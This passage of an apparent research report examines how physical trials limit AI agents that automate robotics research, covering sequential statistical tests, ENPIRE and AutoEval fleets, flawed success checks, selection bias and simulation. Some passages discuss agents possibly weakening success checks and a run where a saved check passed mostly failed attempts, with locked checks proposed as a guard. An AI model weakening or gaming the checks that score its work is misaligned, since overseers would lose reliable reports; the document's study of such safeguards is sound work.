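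*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that also uses partial credit. The test treats each pair of trials as a bet by a gambler who starts with a stake of 1. After each pair, it multiplies the stake by 1 + b(r1 − r0), where r1 and r0 are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and b is the size of the bet, set from earlier results. With b at 0.5, a new policy that scores 0.9 against the old policy's 0.5 raises the stake by 20%. The researcher declares the new policy better if the stake reaches 20. If the new policy isn't better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore check the result after every pair of trials and still keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

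Partial credit helps because a pass/fail check records the same failure for a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves. On existing evaluation data, the new test needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of pass/fail results. In the Toyota evaluation, counting completed steps separated the policies on four of the five difficult tasks, while counting only successes separated them on two, though the test for steps controlled false alarms only approximately. However, the policy that earns more partial credit may succeed less often. For example, a policy that always lifts the mug and then drops it can earn more than one that usually misses the mug but sometimes finishes the task.

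### Choosing which trials to run

Some test conditions are more informative than others. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested one type of policy on three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the position of the camera. They ran every feasible combination, more than 700 physical trials per task and 2,331 in all, at about a minute each. Then they replayed the data to see how few trials would have been enough. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicted the policy's score under every untested condition and repeatedly picked the trial expected to be most informative. With a budget of 100 trials, this method usually matched the best accuracy of random testing using 20 to 40 fewer trials.

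The saving applies to mapping where a single policy does well or badly. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether it also applies to comparing two policies. A map of failures could still save trials indirectly. If the policy fails mainly when the mug is at the left edge of the table, the researcher knows what to fix and where to look for an improvement.

Choosing trials well matters even more when there are many policies. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and 20 make 190. To keep the whole ranking reliable, researchers usually divide the allowed risk of error among all the pairs, so each pair needs stronger evidence. AnyRank instead passes a pair's share of the risk to the remaining pairs once that pair is settled, and it chooses which policy to run next based on the state of the unsettled comparisons. On four RoboArena policies, this roughly halved the number of trials. But in a test with artificial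 data, ranking 20 policies still left five pairs unsettled after about 57,000 trials, which would take one robot 11 weeks of nonstop running at two minutes per trial.

An automated researcher could easily produce 1,000 candidate changes. Suppose 20 of them raise the success rate from 80% to 85% and the rest do nothing. Testing each one with the formula's sample size would find about 16 of the real improvements, along with about 25 useless changes that looked better by luck. Testing the apparent winners a second time would remove nearly all the false ones and add about 4% to the work. But the first round would take 60,000 robot-hours, almost seven years on one arm.

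### How much of the cost better reasoning can remove

The largest saving would come from testing fewer bad ideas. If half of the researcher's proposals were real improvements, instead of one in 50, she would need to test only 40 to include 20 good ones, and the first round would take 2,400 hours instead of 60,000. It is unknown whether automated researchers will be that good at judging ideas about robots.

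Better experimental design can also reduce the trials per idea. A change that raises success from 95% to 97.5% on an easy task might raise it from 50% to 70% on a harder version, and the comparison would take 91 trials per policy instead of 902. The Toyota team aimed for success rates near 50% for a similar reason. Starting both policies from the same positions can help too. If policies with success rates of 80% and 85% had unrelated failures, exactly one would succeed in 29% of pairs of trials. If matching the conditions reduced that to 15%, about 460 pairs would be enough instead of 900. Both methods depend on knowing something about why the robot fails, and a harder task is useful only if improvement on it carries over to the ordinary one.

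Once the researcher has fixed the policies, the task and what each trial records, there are far fewer trials left to save. In simulation, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared their sequential test with an idealized one that was given the policies' success rates in advance. Over three tasks, their test needed 392 trials per policy and the idealized one 289, so knowing the success rates would have saved only about a quarter of the trials. The savings were even smaller in a towel-folding experiment by Badithela and colleagues, where a video model's predictions of which policy would win closely tracked the real results but reduced the number of physical trials only from 204 to 195.

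Fifty independent trials, scored only as success or failure, are too few to reliably tell apart two policies with true success rates of 80% and 85%, however intelligent the researcher is. Thirty arms running in parallel could still finish the 60-hour comparison in two hours, provided that a person or machine resets all thirty tables.

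## Letting AI agents run the trials on a fleet of robots

Picking objects out of a bin barely needs a reset, because the arm can drop each object back in. Researchers at Google used this to keep robots running with little supervision years before AI systems could plan the experiments. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy on more than 580,000 attempts that seven arms made over several weeks. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding, and software compared camera images to check whether the grasp had succeeded. The trained policy succeeded in 96% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects.

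Researchers could reuse the recorded trials to try out new learning algorithms before testing them on robots. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a later version of the algorithm that learned entirely from 559,642 stored trials, which robots had collected over five months. The researchers needed physical robots only for the final test, which consisted of 210 grasps spread over seven arms.

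*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to twelve tasks, such as putting food on a plate or covering an object, again with seven robots. A user defined a task by supplying example videos of the desired outcome, and a neural network learned to judge from the last camera image of a trial whether the robot had achieved it. One trial could count for several related tasks, so an attempt to put something on a plate also served as an example for putting it in a bowl. Sharing every trial with all twelve tasks worked badly, because irrelevant failures swamped the useful ones.

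Google's AutoRT (2024) coordinated a fleet of mobile robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that AutoRT collected data for later training and didn't use each result to decide what to change next. In all these projects, people still did the research, using data the robots supplied.

### Learned resets and success checks

Most tasks need more resetting between trials than a bin of objects does. For example, a drawer has to be closed again after the robot opens it. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that testing OpenVLA, a well-known policy, against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labor. They built a system that runs such tests without a person in the room. A researcher submits a policy to a queue, and the system runs it on a robot, scores it and sends back a report.

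AutoEval replaces the person with two trained models. For the success check, someone steers the arm by hand for about ten minutes and saves roughly 1,000 images of successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues use them to fine-tune a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, such as whether the drawer is open. For the reset, someone spends less than two hours giving about 100 demonstrations of how to put the scene back in order, and a general-purpose robot policy learns to imitate them. Another model checks whether the reset worked, and the robot tries again if it didn't. If several tries fail, or a motor won't restart, the system messages a person on call.

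Over 24 hours, one robot completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times, for about a minute each time. Zhou and colleagues elsewhere give the rate as 500 trials a day. They estimate that a person would have needed about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand, so the robot saved more than 99% of the human time. That figure excludes the one to three hours of human work needed to set up a new task. With setup included, the saving on the first day would be between about 80% and 93%, and it would grow with each further day on the same task.

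The robot also has to wait for whoever is on call. Zhou and colleagues assume that a person responds within 30 minutes during the day but takes eight hours at night. Under that assumption, three interventions at random times would leave the robot stuck for about five hours out of 24. A second robot that could pick up a fallen object would recover most of those five hours, though it would save almost no human labor.

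The automatic scores agreed closely with human ones. For six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials each, the correlation was 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). At 850 trials a day, a single robot would need a little over two days to run the about 1,800 trials it takes to compare success rates of 80% and 85%.

When Zhou and colleagues tested the same policy nine times in a row, its measured success rate began to fall after about eight hours, apparently because the inexpensive arm's motors had overheated. A person working office hours might never notice this problem, but it would make a policy tested in the tenth hour look worse than an equally good one tested in the first. They now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours, which reduces its running time by about 5%.

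### ENPIRE's two stages

With AutoEval, a person still has to think of the change, write the code and submit the new policy. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley handed those steps to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. In their system, ENPIRE, the agents revise a robot's software, test each revision on real robots and use the results to choose the next one. The researchers call this physical autoresearch.

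People take part in the first stage, which prepares a task so that agents can work on it alone. This stage sets limits on where and how the arm may move, and any trial that breaks them counts as a failure and triggers a reset. It also produces a program that checks whether a trial succeeded. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check has to be, and an agent then writes the program. For threading a zip tie, the program finds the strap and the head of the tie in two camera views, checks in each view whether the strap passes through the head, and combines the two results, all in less than 150 milliseconds. The check for inserting a pin combines the camera image with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force. The agents may study the check's errors on a set of test recordings, but they can't train on those recordings or change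 how the score is computed.

The third is a reset routine, which agents assemble from existing tools for recognizing objects and planning movements. To reset after inserting a graphics card, the robot finds the card on the motherboard, grips it, confirms the grip from the motor's torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. For delicate tasks, the routine leaves the robot just before the hardest step, for example with the pin already above its hole. The robot then spends more of its time on the part the policy can't yet do, but the resulting success rate mostly reflects that part.

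Once people are satisfied with these programs, the agents can use them but not edit them. In the second stage, the agents work without human intervention. An agent reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, changes the training code, runs trials, and checks the videos and logs for the cause of any failures. It may write control rules, train a neural network to copy demonstrations, use reinforcement learning, or combine these methods.

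The fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms, at least three cameras, one computer with a single graphics processor, and its own coding agent. The agents share their work through Git, a system for sharing and merging versions of code, so an agent at one station can copy a training recipe that worked at another. The grippers limit their own force, so if a pin is misaligned, the arm stalls without damaging anything. This is essential when nobody is there to press the stop button.

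### What the agents achieved

Xiao and colleagues tested four main tasks on the real robots: pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it (Push-T), putting pins into holes 4 mm wide, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors. They report success rates of 99%. In pin insertion, the agents reached 100% success sooner than an earlier method in which people helped the robot learn.

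In these figures, a trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of retries. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page reports 99% success within eight tries. A policy that succeeded on 44% of single tries would reach that rate if the tries were independent, but they aren't, because the robot continues from wherever the last failure left it. Xiao and colleagues argue that a useful robot has to be able to recover from mistakes, which is reasonable for a pin that can be pushed in again. The single-try rate would matter more for a task where the first mistake breaks the object, and it is hard to infer from the rate within eight tries.

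The agents' goal for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. Even in a single planned test, such a run can't rule out a true success rate of 97%, and the evidence is weaker if the agents keep testing until they get one. A policy with a 97% success rate would have a 71% chance of passing at least one of five separate tests.

Three agents worked on Push-T: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved a simulated version by writing control rules. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction and motion that vary between trials and between robots, whereas the simulator behaved consistently. They then encouraged agents to combine hand-written rules with trained networks. Although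 this is only one task, it supports the worry about physical testing, since the same agents did well with the same method in simulation.

In one pin-insertion run, a team of agents tried more than 80 ideas over about three hours, most of which didn't improve the average success rate. A single change, which kept the reinforcement learning from straying too far from the demonstrations, added 10.8 percentage points. Later changes added about one point each. Some of these later gains may have been luck, because the typical chance error in a test of 50 trials is about 3 points at a success rate of 95%, although averaging over several stations would reduce that error.

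Agents could also pass on what they had learned. After the pin-insertion runs, Xiao and colleagues had them write a summary of which recipes had worked and why. New agents given only this summary, with none of the earlier data or trained policies, reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards. The summary may have saved some physical trials by steering the new agents away from ideas that had already failed.

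### What eight robots added

On Push-T, one agent with one robot took about five hours to reach the target score, and eight agents with eight robots took about two. For pin insertion, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times the resources therefore made the work roughly two and a half times as fast, but used more robot time in total. On Push-T, the fleet used about sixteen robot-hours, compared with about five for the single robot.

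The time-limit formula from the discussion of scarce experiments also applies to added robots, with w now standing for the share of the work that extra stations can't speed up. A fall from five hours to two means that

w + (1 − w)/8 = 2/5

so w is about 0.31. Push-T behaves as if 31% of the work had to happen in sequence. If that share stayed fixed, no number of additional stations could make the search more than 3.2 times as fast, or bring it below about 1.6 hours. The same calculation for pin insertion gives a share of at most 37%.

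But the result could also mean that speed rises by a factor of 2.5 with every eightfold increase in the fleet, without any ceiling. With 64 stations, Push-T would then take 0.8 hours, compared with 1.6 under the formula. Xiao and colleagues tested only fleets of one, four and eight, which is too narrow a range to tell which is right.

Some of the work that must be done in sequence is not physical. As the fleet grew, each robot spent a smaller share of its time running trials. The robots sat idle while agents read logs, wrote code, fixed errors or waited for a response from the language model. In larger teams, the agents also spent more of their time summarizing what the others had done. Their use of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. The total number of tokens needed to produce a successful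 policy rose much faster than the research time fell.

A smaller experiment with Codex on a simplified Push-T task also suggests that thinking took up much of the time. An agent that could view images directly first succeeded after about 55 minutes. When it had to use a separate model to describe each image, it took about 99 minutes, apparently because of the extra calls. An agent with no access to images was faster than the one that relied on descriptions, since it could work out enough from the logs.

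Xiao and colleagues' finding that robots sat idle casts doubt, for the tasks they tested, on their claim that "the binding resource is the agent's robot-access budget, not its compute". If a lone agent's robot is active only half the time, instant thinking could double the agent's pace. The idle time shows that faster agents would have helped. The study can't show how much extra robots alone would have helped, because each new station came with its own agent.

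A laboratory could separate the effects of agents and robots by varying the number of each independently. It would give the same task to one agent with one robot, eight agents sharing one robot, one agent with eight robots, and eight agents with eight robots, and measure how long each took to reach a success rate fixed in advance. If eight agents sharing one robot were nearly as fast as eight agents with eight robots, thinking would be the scarce input. If one agent with eight robots was nearly as fast, robot time would be scarce. If both were much slower, agents and robots would be poor substitutes for each other, which is an assumption of the strong version of the claim about physical testing. A fifth arrangement, with one robot and one agent running on a faster model, would measure the effect of faster thinking without the duplicated work that comes with more agents.

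The laboratory would have to repeat each arrangement several times, because a lucky early idea can cut a search short. Running each of the five arrangements ten times, at five hours per run, would take 250 hours, or about ten and a half days of continuous operation. This would be cheaper than most ways of estimating how easily thinking replaces experiments, and it would measure that directly in robotics instead of borrowing a figure from manufacturing or AI companies.

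### When the success check is wrong

When robots run trials unattended, a program has to decide which ones succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on this task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on failures that researchers had staged or edited into the recordings.

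Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from where an object had moved. They did little better than chance when the outcome depended on whether two parts had made contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to declare success. More reasoning didn't correct this, and the models reasoned longer before their wrong answers than before their correct ones. Cropping the images to the part of the scene that determined the outcome improved the best model's score by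 only about two percentage points. If the camera images don't show whether a pin has reached the bottom of its hole, an automated researcher needs another sensor more than it needs more time to reason.

Errors like these greatly increase the number of trials needed to compare policies. If a check has balanced accuracy B and the same error rates for both policies, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by 2B − 1. At B = 0.77, a true gap of 5 percentage points is measured as 2.7. The table shows how many trials it would take to distinguish success rates of 80% and 85%, using the earlier sample-size formula and a check that is equally accurate on successes and failures.

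| Balanced accuracy of the check | Measured gap, in points | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 902 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 1,270 |
| 0.77 | 2.7 | 4,711 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 38,534 |

At 850 trials a day, one robot would need about two days to compare two policies with a perfect check, and three months with a check that scores 0.60. More trials don't help if the check makes different errors for the two policies. If the new policy often stops with the pin almost inserted, and this looks the same on camera as a full insertion, a longer experiment will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

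A laboratory can beat these scores by building a check for one scene. Navasardyan and colleagues tested models across many robots and camera positions, whereas AutoEval trains its check on the same drawer used in its trials, and ENPIRE's check for pins also measures force. Even so, when Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 automated trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink, they found three in which the reset had failed and the check wrongly recorded a success. That 6% error rate is harmless when one policy is far better than another, but it is larger than the 5-point improvement in the table.

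False successes do more damage when the robot learns from them, as in the simulated run described earlier, where 91% of the attempts that a saved check marked as successes were really failures. Luo and colleagues recommend a check that the learning system can't rewrite, based for example on raw sensor readings, separate instruments or occasional human review. They cite ENPIRE's locked programs as an example. Locking a check keeps an agent from weakening it, deliberately or by accident, but doesn't correct its existing errors, so somebody still has to compare a sample of its results with what really happened.

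### Choosing which revision to keep

Even with accurate checks, an agent can choose the wrong policy. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a main agent directs a series of helper agents through rounds of training and testing. The system has run only in simulation. The main agent adopts a new policy outright only if its measured gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error, and it puts policies with smaller gains through a second test.

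Yu developed this rule after a looser one failed. In an earlier run, the system started with a policy that had succeeded in 55% of simulated trials and tried to raise this above 70%. In an early round, a new version scored 63% over 100 trials, and the system adopted it. Nothing the agents tried in the rest of the 27 completed rounds beat that score. When Yu tested the same version over 1,200 trials, it succeeded in 56.5% of them, so most of the improvement had been luck, and the agents had spent days trying to beat an inflated score. Yu calculated that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates the true success rate by almost 10 points on average. The stricter rule reduces wrong adoptions to about one in a thousand runs.

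Running more trials doesn't make the system better at finding good policies. Yu tested eight versions saved at different points of a single training run, 200 times each. The selection methods could use the results from five tasks, and Yu judged their choices on five others. The final version, which a person could have chosen without any tests, succeeded in 60% of trials on those other tasks. Every method that chose by measured scores did 5.6 to 10 percentage points worse, and the strictest rule did worst. Different versions did best on the two sets of tasks, so additional trials on the first set hardly helped.

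As Yu notes, keeping the last version is easiest to justify when a training run keeps improving, and a run that deteriorated near the end would probably reverse the result. Two other simulation studies that Luo and colleagues cite support testing. In one, an agent that accepted every revision to a robot's software made it worse within a few rounds, while requiring each new version to beat the current one raised success from 51% to 67%. In the other, adopting a newly trained policy only after verifying an improvement gave 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for training on a fixed schedule. Testing seems to help when many revisions do harm and the test resembles the job the robot will do.

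On real robots, these choices would use up scarce trials. Yu ran 5,475 simulated trials, which would take one AutoEval station more than six days. The programs that ran them didn't record how many tokens the main agent used, so the amount of computing its reasoning took is unknown. Yu claims only that a person can leave such a system running without it losing work or adopting many false improvements. That saves the researcher time, but she still has to decide which tasks to test.

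### Whether the loop improves itself

ENPIRE's agents improved robot policies and the code that trained them. The process would be recursive if this work also made the agents better at improving training code, and that helped them improve further. Robotics research might then accelerate without more robots. Luo and colleagues looked for evidence of such recursion in studies of robots that learn from experience. They found that robots' behavior improves, that earlier learning can help later learning, and that some systems improve their own training procedures, but none of the physical studies they reviewed isolated a gain due to recursion.

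Such a gain is hard to isolate because more data, a better starting point or an easier task can also make a later policy better. The agents that inserted graphics cards after reading a summary about pins benefited from earlier research, but they may only have reused a method that happened to fit, rather than become better researchers. Letting robots practice for longer isn't enough either. Luo and colleagues cite work showing that extra data from unattended robots often brings modest gains that level off, and sometimes makes a policy worse.

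The "improver" is the AI system that revises how robots learn. A proposed two-round test would measure whether experience with earlier repairs makes it better at making those revisions.

In the first round, the original improver and a version that has learned from earlier repairs both receive records of the same new failures, with the same tools and budget. Each revises a training procedure, and each procedure trains a new policy from the same starting point. If the experienced improver's procedure produces the better policy, that improver has learned something about making repairs. The failures must be of a kind neither version has seen, or the test would only measure memory.

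In the second round, the experienced improver revises itself twice, once with access to what it learned from past repairs and once without. Each resulting improver then revises a training procedure, which trains another policy. The process counts as recursive only if the improver made with the knowledge outperforms both the one made without it and its own predecessor. This comparison is easiest when the knowledge is in a separate memory that researchers can switch off. If the knowledge is spread through a neural network's weights, removing it also changes the system that does the revising, and Luo and colleagues say that case needs a different design.

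Simulation could screen out weak procedures first, so that only one from each improver is run on the robots. The experienced improver's policy from the first round can be reused in the second, which keeps the test to the four policies and roughly 1,200 training trials mentioned earlier. That estimate covers one repetition of the test and excludes resets and evaluating the finished policies.

The evaluation could easily take longer than the training. If the policies' success rates were 60% and 80%, telling them apart would take about 79 trials each, or 316 for all four. At 80% and 85%, all four would need about 3,600 trials, three times as many as the training. One repetition would then need about 4,800 trials, which would take one AutoEval station less than six days, or eight stations about 17 hours. But the researchers would need several repetitions to allow for chance differences in training,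 and they would have to test other kinds of failure before concluding that the improver had become better in general.

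## Replacing physical trials with simulation

No one has to reset the table between simulated trials, and a laboratory with enough processors can run thousands of them at once. Two kinds of simulator are common in robotics. A physics simulator uses equations for forces, friction and collisions to calculate how objects move. A video world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras would show if the robot made a given movement. In both kinds, a robot behaves somewhat differently than it does in the real world, a difference roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

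Researchers have long trained policies in simulation, especially for walking robots. An automated researcher could also use simulation to choose the next change to a policy and to measure whether the change worked. The evidence so far is more encouraging for choosing changes than for measuring their effects.

### Practicing in a rough simulation

ENPIRE's agents tested their revisions on real robots. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon and two universities in which a coding agent does most of its testing in a simulation it builds itself. The agent assembles a rough copy of the scene from a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects and a library of 3D shapes. It also starts a toolbox of two files, one containing functions for seeing and moving and the other a guide to using them. For each trial, a language model reads both files and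 writes a program for the task, which takes about 30 seconds. The system discards that program afterward, so anything the agent learns has to go into the toolbox.

The first stage uses no physical trials. The agent invents 24 to 32 varied tasks, writes a success check for each, and looks for a weakness that explains several failures. For example, the gripper can't pick up a plate lying flat by reaching straight down. The agent then creates about ten tasks that isolate the weakness and revises the toolbox until performance on them improves. It also retests some tasks it could already do, to check that the revision hasn't broken anything. Four copies of the agent work this way in parallel, for 20 rounds each.

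In the second stage, the agent gets five trials on the real robot for each task. After each trial, the system replays the same program in simulation. If the real robot failed, for example by dropping a plate, but the simulated one succeeds, the agent adjusts the simulator until the replay fails in the same way. It then writes four repairs, each based on a different guess about what went wrong, and tests them on the replayed trial and five new simulated scenes. It reviews the results, decides how far to trust them, and either picks a repair for the next real trial or keeps the old toolbox. A person resets the scene between real trials.

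The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task. Hu and colleagues then tested each finished toolbox ten times. The robot put four plates into a tote in all ten trials, folded a towel in half in eight, and scanned and stowed two objects in eight, or 26 of 30 overall. The strongest competing method, a reimplementation of ENPIRE, succeeded in three of the 30. It had the same five practice trials, far fewer than ENPIRE's own agents used, so the comparison shows which method works better with five trials. The gap might be much smaller with a fleet of robots and hundreds of trials.

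Thirty trials are enough to show that the advantage wasn't luck. At 95% confidence, 26 successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate between 69% and 96%, and three in 30 with a rate between 2% and 27%. The trials are too few to measure how reliable the system is at any one task, since eight successes in ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Hu and colleagues also tested only one type of robot, on one task from each of three families.

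Even this small test took 30 physical trials, twice as many as the 15 used for the adaptation. Distinguishing a toolbox that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 80% would still take about 900 trials of each.

### What simulation and real trials each contributed

Hu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison with a second simulator in place of the real robot, because so many repetitions on hardware would have been impractical. The second simulator used different physics software, and the agent couldn't inspect its code or internal state. Each method attempted seven tasks of each type, with 25 test trials per task. The table gives the average success rates.

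| What the agent could use | Plates | Towels | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice of either kind | 25% | 17% | 1% |
| Simulated practice only | 27% | 36% | 1% |
| Five stand-in trials only | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| Simulated practice, then five stand-in trials | 79% | 39% | 58% |
| The same, with simulated tests of repairs between trials | 94% | 67% | 85% |

On the barcode tasks, simulated practice alone and five physical trials alone each achieved almost nothing, but together they reached 58%. Simulated practice made the five trials far more useful but did not replace them. The number of trials it saved is unknown, because nobody ran the trials-only method long enough to see how many trials it would need to reach 85%.

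The simulated tests between trials helped on all three types of task. On the barcode tasks, limiting the agent to one candidate repair per trial lowered success from 85% to 78%, while using one agent instead of four in the first stage lowered it to 66%, so exploring widely before the robot moved mattered more than having several repairs to choose from. The full system still did poorly at some tasks, such as folding a towel in half, where it succeeded in 44% of trials from one starting position and 32% from another.

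A better model also achieved more with the same five trials. The system succeeded in 67% of the barcode trials with GPT-5.5 as the agent and in 82% with the newer GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that better thinking can substitute for some experiments here.

In a barcode task, each agent's thinking time averaged 5.4 hours in the first stage and 31 minutes in the second, compared with about ten minutes of robot time. Physical work took less than 3% of the total time, excluding human resets and the final test. At that share, the time formula implies that faster computation could speed up development more than thirtyfold before robot time became the limit.

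### Combining real and simulated tests

For measuring a policy, statisticians can calculate how many physical trials a simulator saves. Suppose a researcher runs a number of real trials, simulates each one from the same starting position, and then simulates a great many more positions. The policy succeeds in 70% of the simulated trials that have a real partner and in 75% of all simulated trials. Her real trials therefore probably started from harder positions than average, and she should adjust the real success rate upward:

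adjusted rate = R + b(S_all − S_paired)

R is the success rate in the real trials, S_all and S_paired are the two simulated rates, and b sets how strongly to adjust. Statisticians call this the control variate method.

The best b depends on c, the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally and the extra simulated trials are unlimited, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − 2bc + b². This factor is smallest, at 1 − c², when b = c. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, the researcher then needs only 1 − c² times as many real trials for the same precision.

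| Correlation c | Share of real trials still needed | Trials per policy to tell 80% from 85% | Outcomes the simulator must match, for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 902 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 677 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 325 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 88 | 98% |

The last column shows how hard it is to achieve a high correlation. A simulator that matches the real outcome in 84% of trials removes only a quarter of the physical work. One that always predicted success would be right 80% of the time but save nothing, because its predictions would not distinguish harder trials from easier ones. The saving also shrinks when simulation is limited. With only as many extra simulated trials as real ones, the saving is half that shown in the table.

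Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied a related method, SureSim, to real robots. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They took a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on every object, both in reality and in a physics simulator. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and up to 700 simulated ones, SureSim saved just over 25% of the physical trials.

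By the formula, the saving at that correlation would be about half. SureSim trades some of this saving for an error guarantee that holds for small samples, and it always makes the full adjustment (b = 1) instead of estimating the best one. It is cautious because when Badithela and colleagues tried ordinary control variates in a test between two simulators, the method's error ranges could miss the true score more often as they added simulated trials.

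In tests of a second policy from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved just over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The simulator had reflected that one position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the rest. With all four positions, going from 5,000 to 50,000 simulated trials added almost no benefit, because the remaining error came from the 60 real tests.

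A better simulator would raise the correlation c, but only up to a limit. Badithela and colleagues note that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because of the policy's randomness or tiny changes in lighting and placement. Under this method, c² can't exceed the correlation between two such repeats. If that correlation is 0.5, the researcher still needs at least half the physical trials, however good the simulator is. More careful resets would raise the limit by making the trials more repeatable.

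### How well simulators predict real success

Most studies report a different correlation, between the simulated and real success *rates* of several policies or tasks. A simulator can do well on this measure without predicting individual trials. If one policy succeeds 20% of the time and another 90%, only a very poor simulator would rank them wrongly, but a simulator that ranks them correctly may still be unable to tell an 80% policy from an 85% one.

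*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced an early example, SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common robot test setups for testing policies trained on real data. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes a much broader successor that covers 44 tasks. The company adjusted the simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimeters when given the same commands. For a model trained only on real data, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84. That leaves about 30% of the variation in real scores unexplained, even though the company calibrated the simulation carefully and built some of the robots itself.

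Physics simulators need a model of every object, and matching the look of a real scene can take experts months. A video world model can start from a photograph. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested such a model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using the video generator Veo 2 after further training on robot recordings. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but the model ranked the policies accurately under familiar conditions.

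The team also edited the starting images to add toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up. The model correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least and the unfamiliar object most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. It also helped find dangerous behavior without endangering anyone. In one simulated scene, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and the team reproduced the behavior with real props. However, each simulated trial lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

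Papers on later world models report higher agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, based on 20 real trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. With only six policies, that result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.85. The model was also given the movements each policy had made, which a researcher testing a new policy would not have. The new policy would have to react to the images the model generates, so an early error could affect every later movement.

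Faster simulation can be less accurate. A video model usually refines each prediction in several steps, and using fewer steps makes simulated trials faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared five models at ten steps and at two. At two steps, some of them ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order.

Other errors make a policy look better than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Its own model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. If the error varies from one policy to the next, an error of 7 points can easily hide a 5-point improvement.

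Policies that a simulator's developers never tested are the greater worry. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. An automated researcher would constantly produce such policies.

### What is hard to simulate

Contact is difficult to simulate because tiny differences can decide the outcome. A pin may enter its hole or jam depending on a fraction of a millimeter and on friction, which doesn't show on camera. Soft objects are difficult because they can bend in many ways. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) had four video models generate videos of a robot doing several tasks, converted the videos into movements, and ran those movements in a physics simulator. The simulated robot sometimes closed a drawer or pushed a button,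 but it never turned off a faucet, assembled a burger or folded clothes.

A simulation of a soft object can still help an agent choose what to change. SimEX's cloth simulator was crude, but the real robot folded the towel in eight of ten trials. The agent only needed to learn strategies from the simulator that work on cloth in general, such as flattening the towel after folding it, and could use the real trials to correct the details.

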